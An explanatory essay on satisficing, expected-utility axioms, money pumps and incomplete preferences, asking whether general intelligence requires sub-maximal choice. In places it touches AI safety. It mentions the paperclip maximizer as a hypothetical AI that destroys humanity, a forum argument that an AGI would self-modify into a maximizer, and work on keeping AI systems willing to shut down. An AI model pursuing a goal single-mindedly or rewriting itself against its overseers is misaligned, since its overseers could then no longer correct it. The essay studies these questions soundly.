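# Whether a generally intelligent agent can, or must be able to, choose less than the best outcome

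## What does it mean to choose less than the maximum, and what is being claimed?

Decision theorists usually describe a rational agent as one that takes the best option open to it. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how well this describes a generally intelligent agent. Some hold that such an agent must be able to choose outcomes worth less to it than the best it could get, and that a machine without this ability would be a narrow tool, however powerful. Others hold that intelligence tends to make an agent try to get the most out of every choice.

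Much of the argument uses a thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer. The reference entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* describes a hypothetical AI that values something people would consider almost worthless, such as the number of tiny paperclip shapes in the universe, and that could destroy humanity even though its designers were competent and meant no harm. Such a machine is impossible if no general intelligence could be so single-minded, but possible and avoidable if some general intelligences would be content with a modest number of paperclips. An argument for one of these conclusions may not support the other.

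"General intelligence" has no agreed definition, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The everyday idea is versatility, which *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates by comparing humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour but would drown in the sea, while humans, with no special instinct for flying or for deep water, have built machines that beat the falcon in the air and the sperm whale in the ocean. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes it more abstractly, as a machine that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Below,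 "general agent" means nearly the same thing, an agent competent at a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments.

### Options, outcomes and utility

The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed the parts that models of choice generally need. There are options, the things the agent could do, and within them the smaller set of options that the agent actually considers. There are outcomes, the states of affairs that might follow. There is a payoff, or utility, for each outcome. And there may be probabilities: how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes a particular option. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and you have the option's expected utility:

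EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s), summed over the outcomes s that option a might lead to.

A coin toss that pays 30 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 15, though it never pays 15. A maximizer is an agent that picks an option with the highest expected utility among those available.

Sub-maximal choice means choosing an option that ranks below another available option on the agent's own utility function, the rule U that gives each outcome its number. Whether a choice is sub-maximal can therefore depend on which function counts as the agent's own. A program may store a utility function and consult it, as a chess program does when it scores positions. A designer may have one in mind for a machine that holds no copy of it. An observer may also work one out afterwards from the agent's choices, and can often construct it so that every choice comes out best. Representation theorems cover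 when this is possible.

### Simon's house seller

Simon saw no evidence that people do these sums, or could, in a choice of any complexity. He proposed instead that an agent classes outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and looks for an option that is good enough. He took the boundary between the two from psychology, where it was called the "aspiration level". The word "satisfice" is not in the 1955 article. He used it in 1956, when he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimize. *Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), gives the modern definition, in which the agent searches for an alternative that meets an aspiration level instead of optimizing.

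Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet a rational person would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, because buyers turn up one after another and he has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

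In an appendix, Simon derived the optimal acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is on each day. Today's acceptance price should equal the expected sale price if the house does not sell today and the seller sets his later prices optimally. He can calculate it by working backwards from the last day. Suppose he is sure of $15,000 on the last day, and that on the day before he will get an offer of either $10,000 or $21,000, with equal chances. He would refuse the low offer and take the high one, so his expected sale price going into that day is half of $21,000 plus half of $15,000, which is $18,000. That is his acceptance price one day earlier, when he should refuse an offer of $16,000 and take one of $25,000.

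This seller stops at the first offer that passes a threshold, but he is still a maximizer, because his stopping rule gives the highest expected price. Accepting a "good enough" offer therefore doesn't prove that someone has chosen less than the maximum. The seller also never takes $16,000 when he has an offer of $25,000, because Simon has him accept the highest offer if several pass the threshold on the same day.

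Real sellers lack the information for this calculation. On Simon's account, they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. They may well end up with less than the best policy would have brought them, but this is because they cannot work out what that policy is, which differs from seeing a better option and declining it.

### Four options and six agents

A case with everything in plain view removes the excuse of ignorance. Suppose a designer has given an agent a stored utility function that counts paperclips one for one, and the agent knows that exactly four options are open to it:

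- A: 9 paperclips for certain
- B: a 90% chance of 10 paperclips, otherwise none
- C: a 50% chance of 30 paperclips, otherwise none
- D: 12 paperclips for certain

What the agent accepts depends on its rule of choice. The numbers in the table are the ones that each rule looks at.

| Agent | A | B | C | D | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of expected paperclips | 9 | 9 | 15 | 12 | C |
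| Maximizer of expected paperclips capped at 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 9 | A or D |
| Satisficer: expectation of at least 9 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 12 | any |
| Agent aiming at an expectation of exactly 9 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 12 | A or B |
| Agent content with 80% of the best expectation (12) | 9 | 9 | 15 | 12 | C or D |
| Simon's 1955 rule: every possible outcome at least 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | A or D |

People confuse the capped maximizer with the satisficer more than any other pair, because both use the number 9 and both seem to want only a limited amount. The capped agent, though, has a different utility function, one on which a tenth paperclip is worth nothing, and it maximizes that function. It rejects option B, which leaves a 10% chance of no paperclips, because A and D carry no such risk. When it takes A, with 12 paperclips on offer, it gives up nothing it values. A forum question, *Is there a trick to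 write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, puts the distinction in symbols. The capped agent uses E[min(U, t)], which caps each outcome at the threshold t before averaging, while the satisficer uses min(E[U], t), which caps the average. Option B is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 to the capped agent and min(9, 9) = 9 to the satisficer.

The satisficer in the table can truly choose sub-maximally. It counts every paperclip and ranks C highest, but its rule also allows it to choose A. Simon (1953), in an earlier draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed this version, which accepts any option whose expected payoff reaches a constant k. His published rule is stricter and requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. With the options in the table, it accepts the same two as the capped maximizer, A and D. If those were removed, the capped maximizer would pick B, the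 better of two poor gambles, while an agent on Simon's published rule would find nothing acceptable and have to lower its standard or look for more options.

The description of a satisficer so far leaves open which acceptable option it takes. A reply to the same forum question observed that satisficers have no standard definition. Simon suggested that the agent examines options in sequence and takes the first that passes, so its choice depends on the search order. If C comes first, the satisficer does what the maximizer does. Simon also thought that an agent's aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. In the paperclip case, all four options pass at a threshold of 9. An agent that kept raising its threshold as long as more than one option passed would go through 12, where C and D are left, and end with C alone. Simon's model therefore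 already raises the question of whether an agent can keep settling for less than the maximum.

The agent that aims at exactly 9 is the only one that turns down C and D for offering too much. How to build such an agent is a design question covered in a separate literature. The agent content with 80% of the best has to know that the best is 15, or at least have an upper bound on it, before it can tell that 12 is enough. An agent with a fixed threshold can stop without learning how good the best option is.

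Judging by the numbers, settling for less in the paperclip case looks foolish. Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing under risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the agent does not. The paperclip case involves only risk. It shows that the satisficer's rule is coherent enough to write down and follow, but doesn't explain why a clever agent would want it.

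### Three things "able to choose less" can mean

An agent may fail to find the best option. It overlooks C, compares the other three, and chooses D, believing that no option is better. Every agent with finite time and memory makes mistakes like this. They show an ability to choose less than the best only in the sense that the agent can err.

An agent may produce less than it could because someone asks it to, and still be maximizing. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the AGI people want as a system that can solve any solvable task and that its users can steer towards any particular one. If a user asks such a system for nine paperclips, it makes nine. In reinforcement learning, the method the paper discusses, designers try to set the reward so that solving the requested task earns more than anything else would. If the task is to make nine paperclips, an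 agent that makes nine gets the maximum reward, and a tenth would add nothing.

An agent may also choose less than the best by its own ranking. It knows C is available, ranks C above D after counting everything it cares about, and still takes D. The ranking has to count everything, because an agent may give up one thing for the sake of another. A chess player who loses a game on purpose to cheer up a child has chosen less chess success, but if she cares more about the child than about the game, she has chosen what she ranks best. Stories about clever agents that decline to win are very often like this, and that kind of ability is consistent with the view that intelligent agents maximize.

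### Four claims in one

The claim, as usually shortened, is that a generally intelligent agent must be able to choose outcomes it values less than the best it could get. This combines four questions, and different evidence bears on each.

One claim is that an agent can be general and also choose less than the maximum. A single example would prove this, whether a real agent or a full specification on paper.

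Another claim, necessity, is that every general agent must be able to choose less than the best. A single general agent without this ability would refute the claim, but no number of general agents that settle for less would prove it. An agent that has always chosen the best so far may still be able to do otherwise, so a counterexample has to be an agent whose way of choosing rules out sub-maximal choice in every situation it could face.

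Stability is a separate question. A general agent that settles for enough today might stop doing so after it has learned more, built other machines or rewritten its own program. Compatibility could be true even if the agent settled for enough only briefly. Necessity would not guarantee stability either, since it would imply only that an agent that lost the ability was no longer general.

Last comes the question of what real systems do, people and present-day AI included, and only observation and experiment can answer it.

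These claims are easy to confuse. In the forum thread *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?*, the person asking pointed out that humans are among the most intelligent things in existence and do not seem to fit the description. One person agreed that not every conceivable general intelligence is a utility maximizer, citing humans, which is a claim about compatibility. Another made a claim about stability, arguing that a non-maximizing AGI would make more progress towards its goals if it turned itself into a maximizer, with exceptions such as an AGI that has a goal of not modifying itself. Someone else made a claim about real systems, answering that all machine learning systems to date are utility maximizers because training adjusts them to minimize a measure of error. This drew the fair objection that a trained model in use need not behave like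 the process that trained it. All of these claims could be true together without settling whether a generally intelligent agent must be able to choose less than the best outcome.

### Who makes the necessity claim?

A search found no canonical source that states, in terms of utility, that general intelligence requires the ability to choose less than the best, though one may exist. It did find a handful of related claims, which are easy to read as stronger than they are.

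The closest published statement is in the physicist David Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). An AGI is capable of learning to win at chess, he writes, "but also of choosing not to." It might decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting continuation, or invent a new game. A "mere AI" can do none of this. Deutsch's reason is that chess programs have improved by restricting their search ever more narrowly to lines of play likely to reach a fixed goal, whereas an AGI looks for better goals under constraints it does not yet know. On his view, objectives are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates and revises them while thinking. This is a claim about what generality requires, but Deutsch never mentions utility or maxima. A player who prefers an interesting game to a won one, and gets the most interesting game available, has still maximized something. The necessity claim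 also requires that the agent can fall short of its new objective on purpose, and Deutsch does not argue for that.

The forum post *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* makes a similar argument. It argues that the best possible paperclip maximizer could not question its goal, since questioning might lead it to make fewer paperclips. It would therefore lack doubt and self-reflection, and be a bundle of special-purpose systems with no general intelligence. A commenter replied that most people use "AGI" for an AI that can solve lots of problems in lots of environments, and that some AIs which cannot question their final goals would qualify. The commenter seems right about usage. But the post, like Deutsch's essay, is about giving up a goal, and an agent that never gives up its goal could still settle for achieving a modest amount of it.

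This list does not include the psychologist Steven Pinker. In a passage that ArtsJournal reposted as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursues one goal while oblivious to every other goal "artificially stupid". He objects to the system ignoring its other goals, but an agent could weigh all of its goals together and still maximize the total. If anything, his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) weighs against the necessity claim, because he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself".

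An older remark is closer in wording. In the online reading group for which Katja Grace (2014) wrote *Superintelligence 12*, a participant said that people satisfice and that an intelligent machine would too. The participant was predicting how such machines will work, not claiming that a machine that did otherwise would not be intelligent.

The popular form of this idea starts from the human case. Jobst Heitzig's *My lab’s small AI safety agenda* is a plan for building AI agents that, for safety reasons, do not optimize. One reader objected that any agent that avoids trading in circles at a loss has a goal that a utility function can describe. Another replied that they themselves fit the description of an AGI "and yet I do not have a utility function", so the theorem behind the objection must rest on an assumption that general intelligence does not require.

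When someone relayed the standard answer, that humans do have a utility function but approximate it imperfectly, Heitzig replied that this depends on what "have" means. It might mean that one could in principle measure the value of a person's life, even if the person does not know the measure. It might mean that the brain stores a function and clumsily tries to maximize it, or only that an observer can interpret the person's behaviour as maximizing something. He wanted evidence for the first two and regarded the last as the "as if" argument that economists use to defend their models.

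*Human ≠ AGI* denies outright that humans are general, and Goldfeder and colleagues suggest the same by asking whether we are. On that view, humans are not an example of a general intelligence without a utility function. Under Bales's definition, which sets the bar at human ability, the example stands. Even then, it shows only that generality does not require a utility function, not that every general intelligence must be able to choose less than the best. And if the reader's remark is literally true, the example is not even a case of sub-maximal choice as defined above, because an agent with no utility function of its own has no maximum to fall below.

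## Does rational choice already amount to maximizing?

A more sweeping objection is that even an agent with its own utility function cannot choose less than the maximum. Suppose someone chooses 12 paperclips for certain over a gamble that would bring her 15 on average. On this view, utility is whatever a person's choices maximize, so she must have wanted something more than the extra paperclips, perhaps safety or a quick decision. Once we count that too, she got what she wanted most. If this is right, nobody has ever made a sub-maximal choice, and general intelligence can hardly require an ability that no agent could have.

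### A utility function for every program

The objection has an exact form. Take any program P that gives one output for each input, and write P(x) for its output on the input x. Then define a function f that scores every pair of an input x and a possible output y:

f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise.

For every input, P gives the output with the highest score, so P "maximizes" f. This works for a chess program, a thermostat or a satisficer. If the satisficer takes option A, 9 paperclips for certain, then f gives A a score of 1 and the other three options 0. Bales makes the same point about expected utility. If we assign positive utility to whatever an agent does and zero to everything else it could have done, the agent counts as a maximizer however it behaves.

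Jobst Heitzig discussed this construction in a forum thread about his plan for AI agents that do not optimize. He accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows anything about maximizing. He uses "maximization" to mean an activity in which someone or something starts with a function, searches for its highest value, and only then learns where that value lies. With f, the program comes first, and a person who already knows its outputs writes a function to fit them, so Heitzig concludes that behaving like a maximizer does not make the program one.

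Heitzig says the same of machine learning. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Someone may well be able to write down a reward function that a given policy maximizes, but that doesn't mean the training process looked for the best policy under that function or any other. A function written down afterwards played no part in choosing the policy. He cares about the difference because he thinks the danger lies in an agent, or the algorithm that trains it, choosing behaviour by maximizing an imperfect objective.

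Someone who only wants to predict an agent may not care how it works inside. Bales, for instance, asks only whether advanced AI systems will act *as if* they maximized expected utility. But f is useless for prediction too, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what P will do. A utility function is informative about an agent only if we can specify it, at least in part, before seeing the choice it has to explain. In the paperclip case we can, because the designer stored a function that counts paperclips one for one, and that function ranks A below C. The objection replaces the stored function with another one, which the satisficer maximizes.

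### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A more serious case for maximizing puts limits on the function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences fit together in certain ways, a single utility function captures all of them, gambles included. Their theorem concerns prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Option C, a 50% chance of 30 paperclips and otherwise none, is a prospect, and so is 12 paperclips for certain. Write X ≿ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X, meaning that X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. There are four axioms:

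- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then a gamble that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z is better than one that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z, for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

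An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

*Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of anything in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and otherwise the worst. Suppose the worst outcome is no paperclips, the best is 30, and an agent likes 12 for certain exactly as much as a 60% chance of 30. Then 12 paperclips have a utility of 0.6. Option C has a utility of only 0.5, so this agent prefers the certain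 12. It gives up three paperclips on average but still maximizes expected utility, because its utility is not proportional to the number of paperclips. The textbook observes that most people would likewise rather have a million dollars than a coin toss for two million.

When an agent settles for fewer paperclips or less money, it may be choosing sub-maximally or it may just have a curved utility function, and we can't tell which from a single choice. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores the utility function u, multiplies anything by a probability or searches for a maximum, since an agent could satisfy all four axioms out of habit. It also doesn't show that any real agent satisfies the axioms, and it puts no limits on what the agent wants.

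An agent's choices can also differ from its preferences. The satisficer with a threshold of 9 ranks every prospect by expected paperclips, and that ranking satisfies all four axioms. But the satisficer picks A, even though it ranks another prospect higher. If "preference" means the agent's own ranking, the theorem is compatible with choosing less than the best.

Bales instead defines preferences as dispositions to choose, and on this definition the satisficer violates the independence axiom. Offered 9 paperclips or 8, it takes the 9, because 8 is below its threshold. It could also be offered two gambles on a fair coin. Both give 30 paperclips on tails, but on heads one gives 9 and the other gives 8. The gambles average 19.5 and 19 paperclips, so both meet the threshold and the satisficer will take either. Independence requires it to still prefer the gamble with the 9. On this definition,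 then, a satisficer does not maximize the expected utility of any function of paperclips alone. Only a function that depends on more than paperclips, such as f, could make it a maximizer.

### Maximal and optimal

The textbook's argument for completeness, which seems the least controversial of the axioms, is that an agent has to act, and by acting it implicitly prefers one outcome to another. But the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, so a choice need not reveal a completed judgement.

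Sen separates two standards that coincide when preferences are complete. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option available. It is maximal if no available option is better. David Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides, uses three options to show how the standards come apart:

- x: saving a human life
- y: winning a cash prize
- y+: winning a slightly larger cash prize

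Suppose you can save a life (x) or take one of two prizes, y and y+. You prefer y+ to y, but you don't think saving the life is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as either prize. None of the three options is optimal, meaning at least as good as every other, because y is worse than y+ and you can't rank x against y+. But x and y+ are both maximal, because no available option is better than either of them, while y is not, because y+ is better. You could never choose here if you insisted on an optimal option, but you could take x or y+ if you required only a maximal one.

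A person can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) gives a test for the difference in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Either person may choose by tossing a coin, so having to act doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent.

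In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley suggests that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives use an objective that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He bases this on proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking of possible populations can respect a handful of strong moral intuitions at once. A system that faces an unranked pair could ask a person, look for a clearly better option, pick at random or do nothing. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

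If gaps are rational, an agent with gaps can choose rationally without having a utility function, so rational choice does not amount to maximizing one. This supports the necessity claim less than it seems to. In the example of the life and the prizes, an agent that saves the life has not chosen something it values less than the money. It would make a sub-maximal choice, or the closest equivalent for an agent without a utility function, only if it took y when y+ was available, and Sen's standard forbids that.

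### The dean's three contracts

The best-known argument that capable agents will satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates one can be exploited, meaning it will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Bales traces this argument to the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this argument, a highly capable agent wouldn't accept such trades, so it satisfies the axioms and, by the theorem, acts as if it maximized expected utility.

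The series of trades is a money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with one from the 1950s. A university has offered you a job, and there are three possible contracts:

- A: full professor, $5,000
- B: associate professor, $5,500
- C: assistant professor, $6,000

You prefer contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. But you prefer C to A, because C pays a thousand dollars more. You hold A. The dean lets you swap it for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, and then B for A for $20 more. You have lost $60 and hold the same contract as before, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

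This version only works on people who don't look ahead. If you know all three offers in advance, you can see that if you swap C for B, you will also accept the last offer and end up paying for A. You would rather keep C, so you refuse the swap. You have then spent $20 on a contract you prefer to your old one, which is an ordinary purchase.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers to catch an agent with foresight. Suppose the dean announces the whole schedule at the start. He will first ask for $20 to leave you with A and end the meeting. If you refuse, he will offer you B in exchange for A, free of charge. If you refuse that, he will offer C in exchange for A, also free. If you refuse all three offers, you keep A and pay nothing. You work backwards:

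1. At the last offer you would take C, because you prefer it to A.
2. Refusing B therefore means getting C. You prefer B to C, so you would take B.
3. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B. You prefer A to B, even with $20 less in your pocket, so you pay.

You could have kept A for nothing by saying no three times. You pay because your preferences are circular, not because the dean knows something you don't or because you make a mistake in working out what you will do. If small changes in your wealth don't change your preferences, he can lengthen the schedule until the first payment is more than a million dollars.

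An agent could try to answer a money pump argument by redescribing what it wants. Bales gives the example of someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Perhaps the agent wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case it didn't trade in a circle and got everything it wanted for three pennies. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, no agent ever trades in a circle, for the same reason that every program maximizes f. Gustafsson's limit is that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference. That seems sensible, but it means that we can't use a money pump to show that an agent is irrational until we have decided which of its concerns are reasonable.

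### Where the argument from exploitation fails

Bales argues that each premise he finds in the argument is false, and for each he offers a weaker claim that might be true.

One premise is that an agent that violates any of the axioms can be money-pumped. Gustafsson agrees that this isn't true of continuity. The closest case is an agent that dreads some catastrophe so much that it would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and just as much to remove a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. That may be foolish, but each penny lowers the agent's risk, so the agent never faces a certain loss. It's also not obvious that a capable AI system would avoid such preferences. Bales imagines one that promotes wellbeing and treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. He thinks it reasonable to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption in a model, as long as people remember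 that it is one. There are also formal models without continuity, though they may predict less.

Bales sees more problems with the premise that capable systems will avoid exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the kind of circular preferences that the dean exploited. This happens when, for example, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Boards have not abandoned voting, presumably because these circles rarely harm them much or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent creature notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, so it has more preferences that can conflict.

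Satisfying the axioms may not protect an agent much. To exploit a violation, someone must know about it, want to use it and have the right goods to trade. A determined exploiter can also turn to fraud, threats or better information, which work even on a perfect maximizer. The agent might save more money by learning about financial markets than by putting the same effort into making its preferences consistent. An AI system with circular preferences may also not want to correct them in a successor it builds. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. Its maker prefers C, so it will see the successor as paying to make things worse.

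The last premise is that knowing a system will act as if it maximized expected utility is useful. Bales rejects this because every possible behaviour fits that description. The description is informative only if we have independent reasons to think that the system has one kind of utility function and not another. Such reasons might come from studying how developers train AI today, or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals.

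Bales still thinks that the risk of exploitation may push advanced AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. He recommends using expected utility alongside other models, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness. His examples from business and biology are suggestive at best, as he says, but the argument he is criticizing depends on capable systems avoiding exploitation altogether, and he gives good reasons to doubt that this would be worth it to them. His claim about tendencies leaves it possible for a general agent to choose less than the best, and at most gives a reason to expect such choices to become rarer as agents become more capable.

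### Can an agent with gaps protect itself?

Thornley challenges the argument from exploitation on a different point, completeness. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximizer or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. According to the complete class theorem, a policy for responding to observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible situation a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

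The answer then depends on whether someone can pump money out of an agent with gaps in its preferences. In the simplest attempt, you hold the egg and cannot rank it against the album. A trader offers to swap your egg for a choice between the album and the egg less a dollar. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might accept. You cannot rank the album against the egg less a dollar either, so you might then choose the egg and end up with what you started with, less a dollar.

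You might, but your preferences never require you to. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, you will not accept the egg less a dollar, so you take the album. He proves that this policy never makes you act against your preferences if your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the offers and your later choices. Suppose you turned down X and now face Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because you like it less than X. The policy could make you act against your preferences only if you also liked Z less than Y. But then, by transitivity, you would like both Y and Z less than X, and with foresight you would not have turned down X.

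Gustafsson's book describes a money pump that works against a more careful agent. The pump consists of four offers in sequence, and the agent knows about all of them from the start.

| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the egg less $1 | go to offer 2 |
| 2 | the egg less $2 | go to offer 3 |
| 3 | the album | go to offer 4 |
| 4 | the album less $1 | keep the egg |

Again we reason backward from the last offer. At offer 4 you can't rank the egg against the album less a dollar, so you might choose either. If you refuse offer 3, then, you might end up with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and you can't end up with anything you prefer to the album. A cautious agent therefore accepts offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again you might choose either. If you refuse offer 1, then, you might end up with the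 egg less $2, and you can't end up with anything you prefer to the egg less $1. So this time caution requires you to accept offer 1 and pay a dollar for an egg you already owned.

The reasoning relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still ahead of you matter, not those you turned down earlier. Thornley's policy violates this principle, and an agent that follows the policy avoids the money pump. The agent won't accept the egg less $2 after refusing the egg less $1, or the album less $1 after refusing the album. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to the album or the egg with no money deducted, so the agent refuses it.

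Gustafsson thinks that a rational agent has no reason to let a lost option influence its choice. He may be right about rationality, but the question here is what a capable agent could be like, and an engineer could build a machine that keeps a list of the options it has turned down. In the four-offer pump, a machine with that list does better than one that ignores lost options. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, but he doesn't argue for this.

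If the money pump for completeness fails, most of the others lose a premise they need. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his near-argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms. The dean's trick still works, because it needs only a cycle of strict preferences. Without completeness, exploitation arguments can show only that an agent should not have such cycles, which is a much weaker requirement than having a utility function.

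Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, which may be a harder condition for an agent with gaps to meet than it looks. Ryan Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible decision theory for such agents will violate transitivity if it includes the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, uses a weaker assumption, that no circle of preferences contains a strict one. His agent considers its available plans, sets aside any that its preferences rule out, and follows one of the rest, avoiding any plan that another acceptable plan dominated earlier. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

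The agent might still gradually fill the gaps in its preferences as it respects its earlier choices, until it behaves like a maximizer. Petersen calls this trammelling. He pictures a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen argues that when the agent knows what choices may lie ahead, trammelling amounts to no more than this. When choices turn up that the agent had never thought of, some gaps can close for practical purposes, but not all of them need to. He proves that if the options fall into groups, with everything comparable inside a group and nothing comparable between groups, at least as many options as there are groups will always be left to arbitrary choice.

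A commenter objected that an agent following this rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so the trammelling has simply happened all at once. This mattered to the commenter because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to keep AI systems willing to shut down, which depends on how the system behaves after it has picked. On whether rational choice must be maximizing, Petersen has the stronger argument. If a utility function had governed the mule all along, it must have given hay and water equal value, and an extra handful of hay would then have made the mule choose the hay, which need not happen if the mule has a preferential gap.

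### The best case for coherence

Defenders of coherence arguments can grant much of this. A commenter on Thornley's post offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said did not exist. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move between any two possible worlds, negative if it would need to be paid, and no round trip ever loses it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, since otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley replied that this rules out only circular preferences. The commenter had already pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move, and accepted that no theorem gets from "no dominated strategies" alone to a utility function. But the commenter thought it odd to ask for one, because any plain-English summary of a theorem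 leaves out some assumptions. They ended up agreeing on nearly all of the substance, including that coherence theorems cannot by themselves show that an AI system will pursue goals.

In *Why not subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell make the stronger claim that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be a utility maximizer. They model an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose the committee holds an egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. A member who prefers the egg to the album vetoes the first swap, so the committee misses a free dollar. Thornley agrees that such a committee does badly, but attributes this to its rule of looking only one trade ahead. An agent that planned both trades together could collect the dollar without closing its gaps.

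The case for coherence holds even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and staples. In the morning it trades two staples for a paperclip, and in the afternoon it trades a paperclip for one staple, so it ends the day one staple short. Every agent with limited resources makes trades like these whenever it spends an hour or a kilo of steel on one thing rather than another. To avoid the waste, it needs consistent exchange rates between the things it wants, and a full set of those is close to a utility function. In a passage that Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky adds that many different theorems point to this structure and that no rival has comparable support.

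The same reasoning counts against some satisficers. An agent that accepts anything worth at least 9 paperclips would let someone swap its 12 for 9. The damage stops at 9, whereas the dean can go on indefinitely, and the agent could prevent it by refusing to trade down. But if it chooses A, 9 for certain, from a list that includes D, 12 for certain, it gives up three paperclips it wanted, which a more competent agent would not do.

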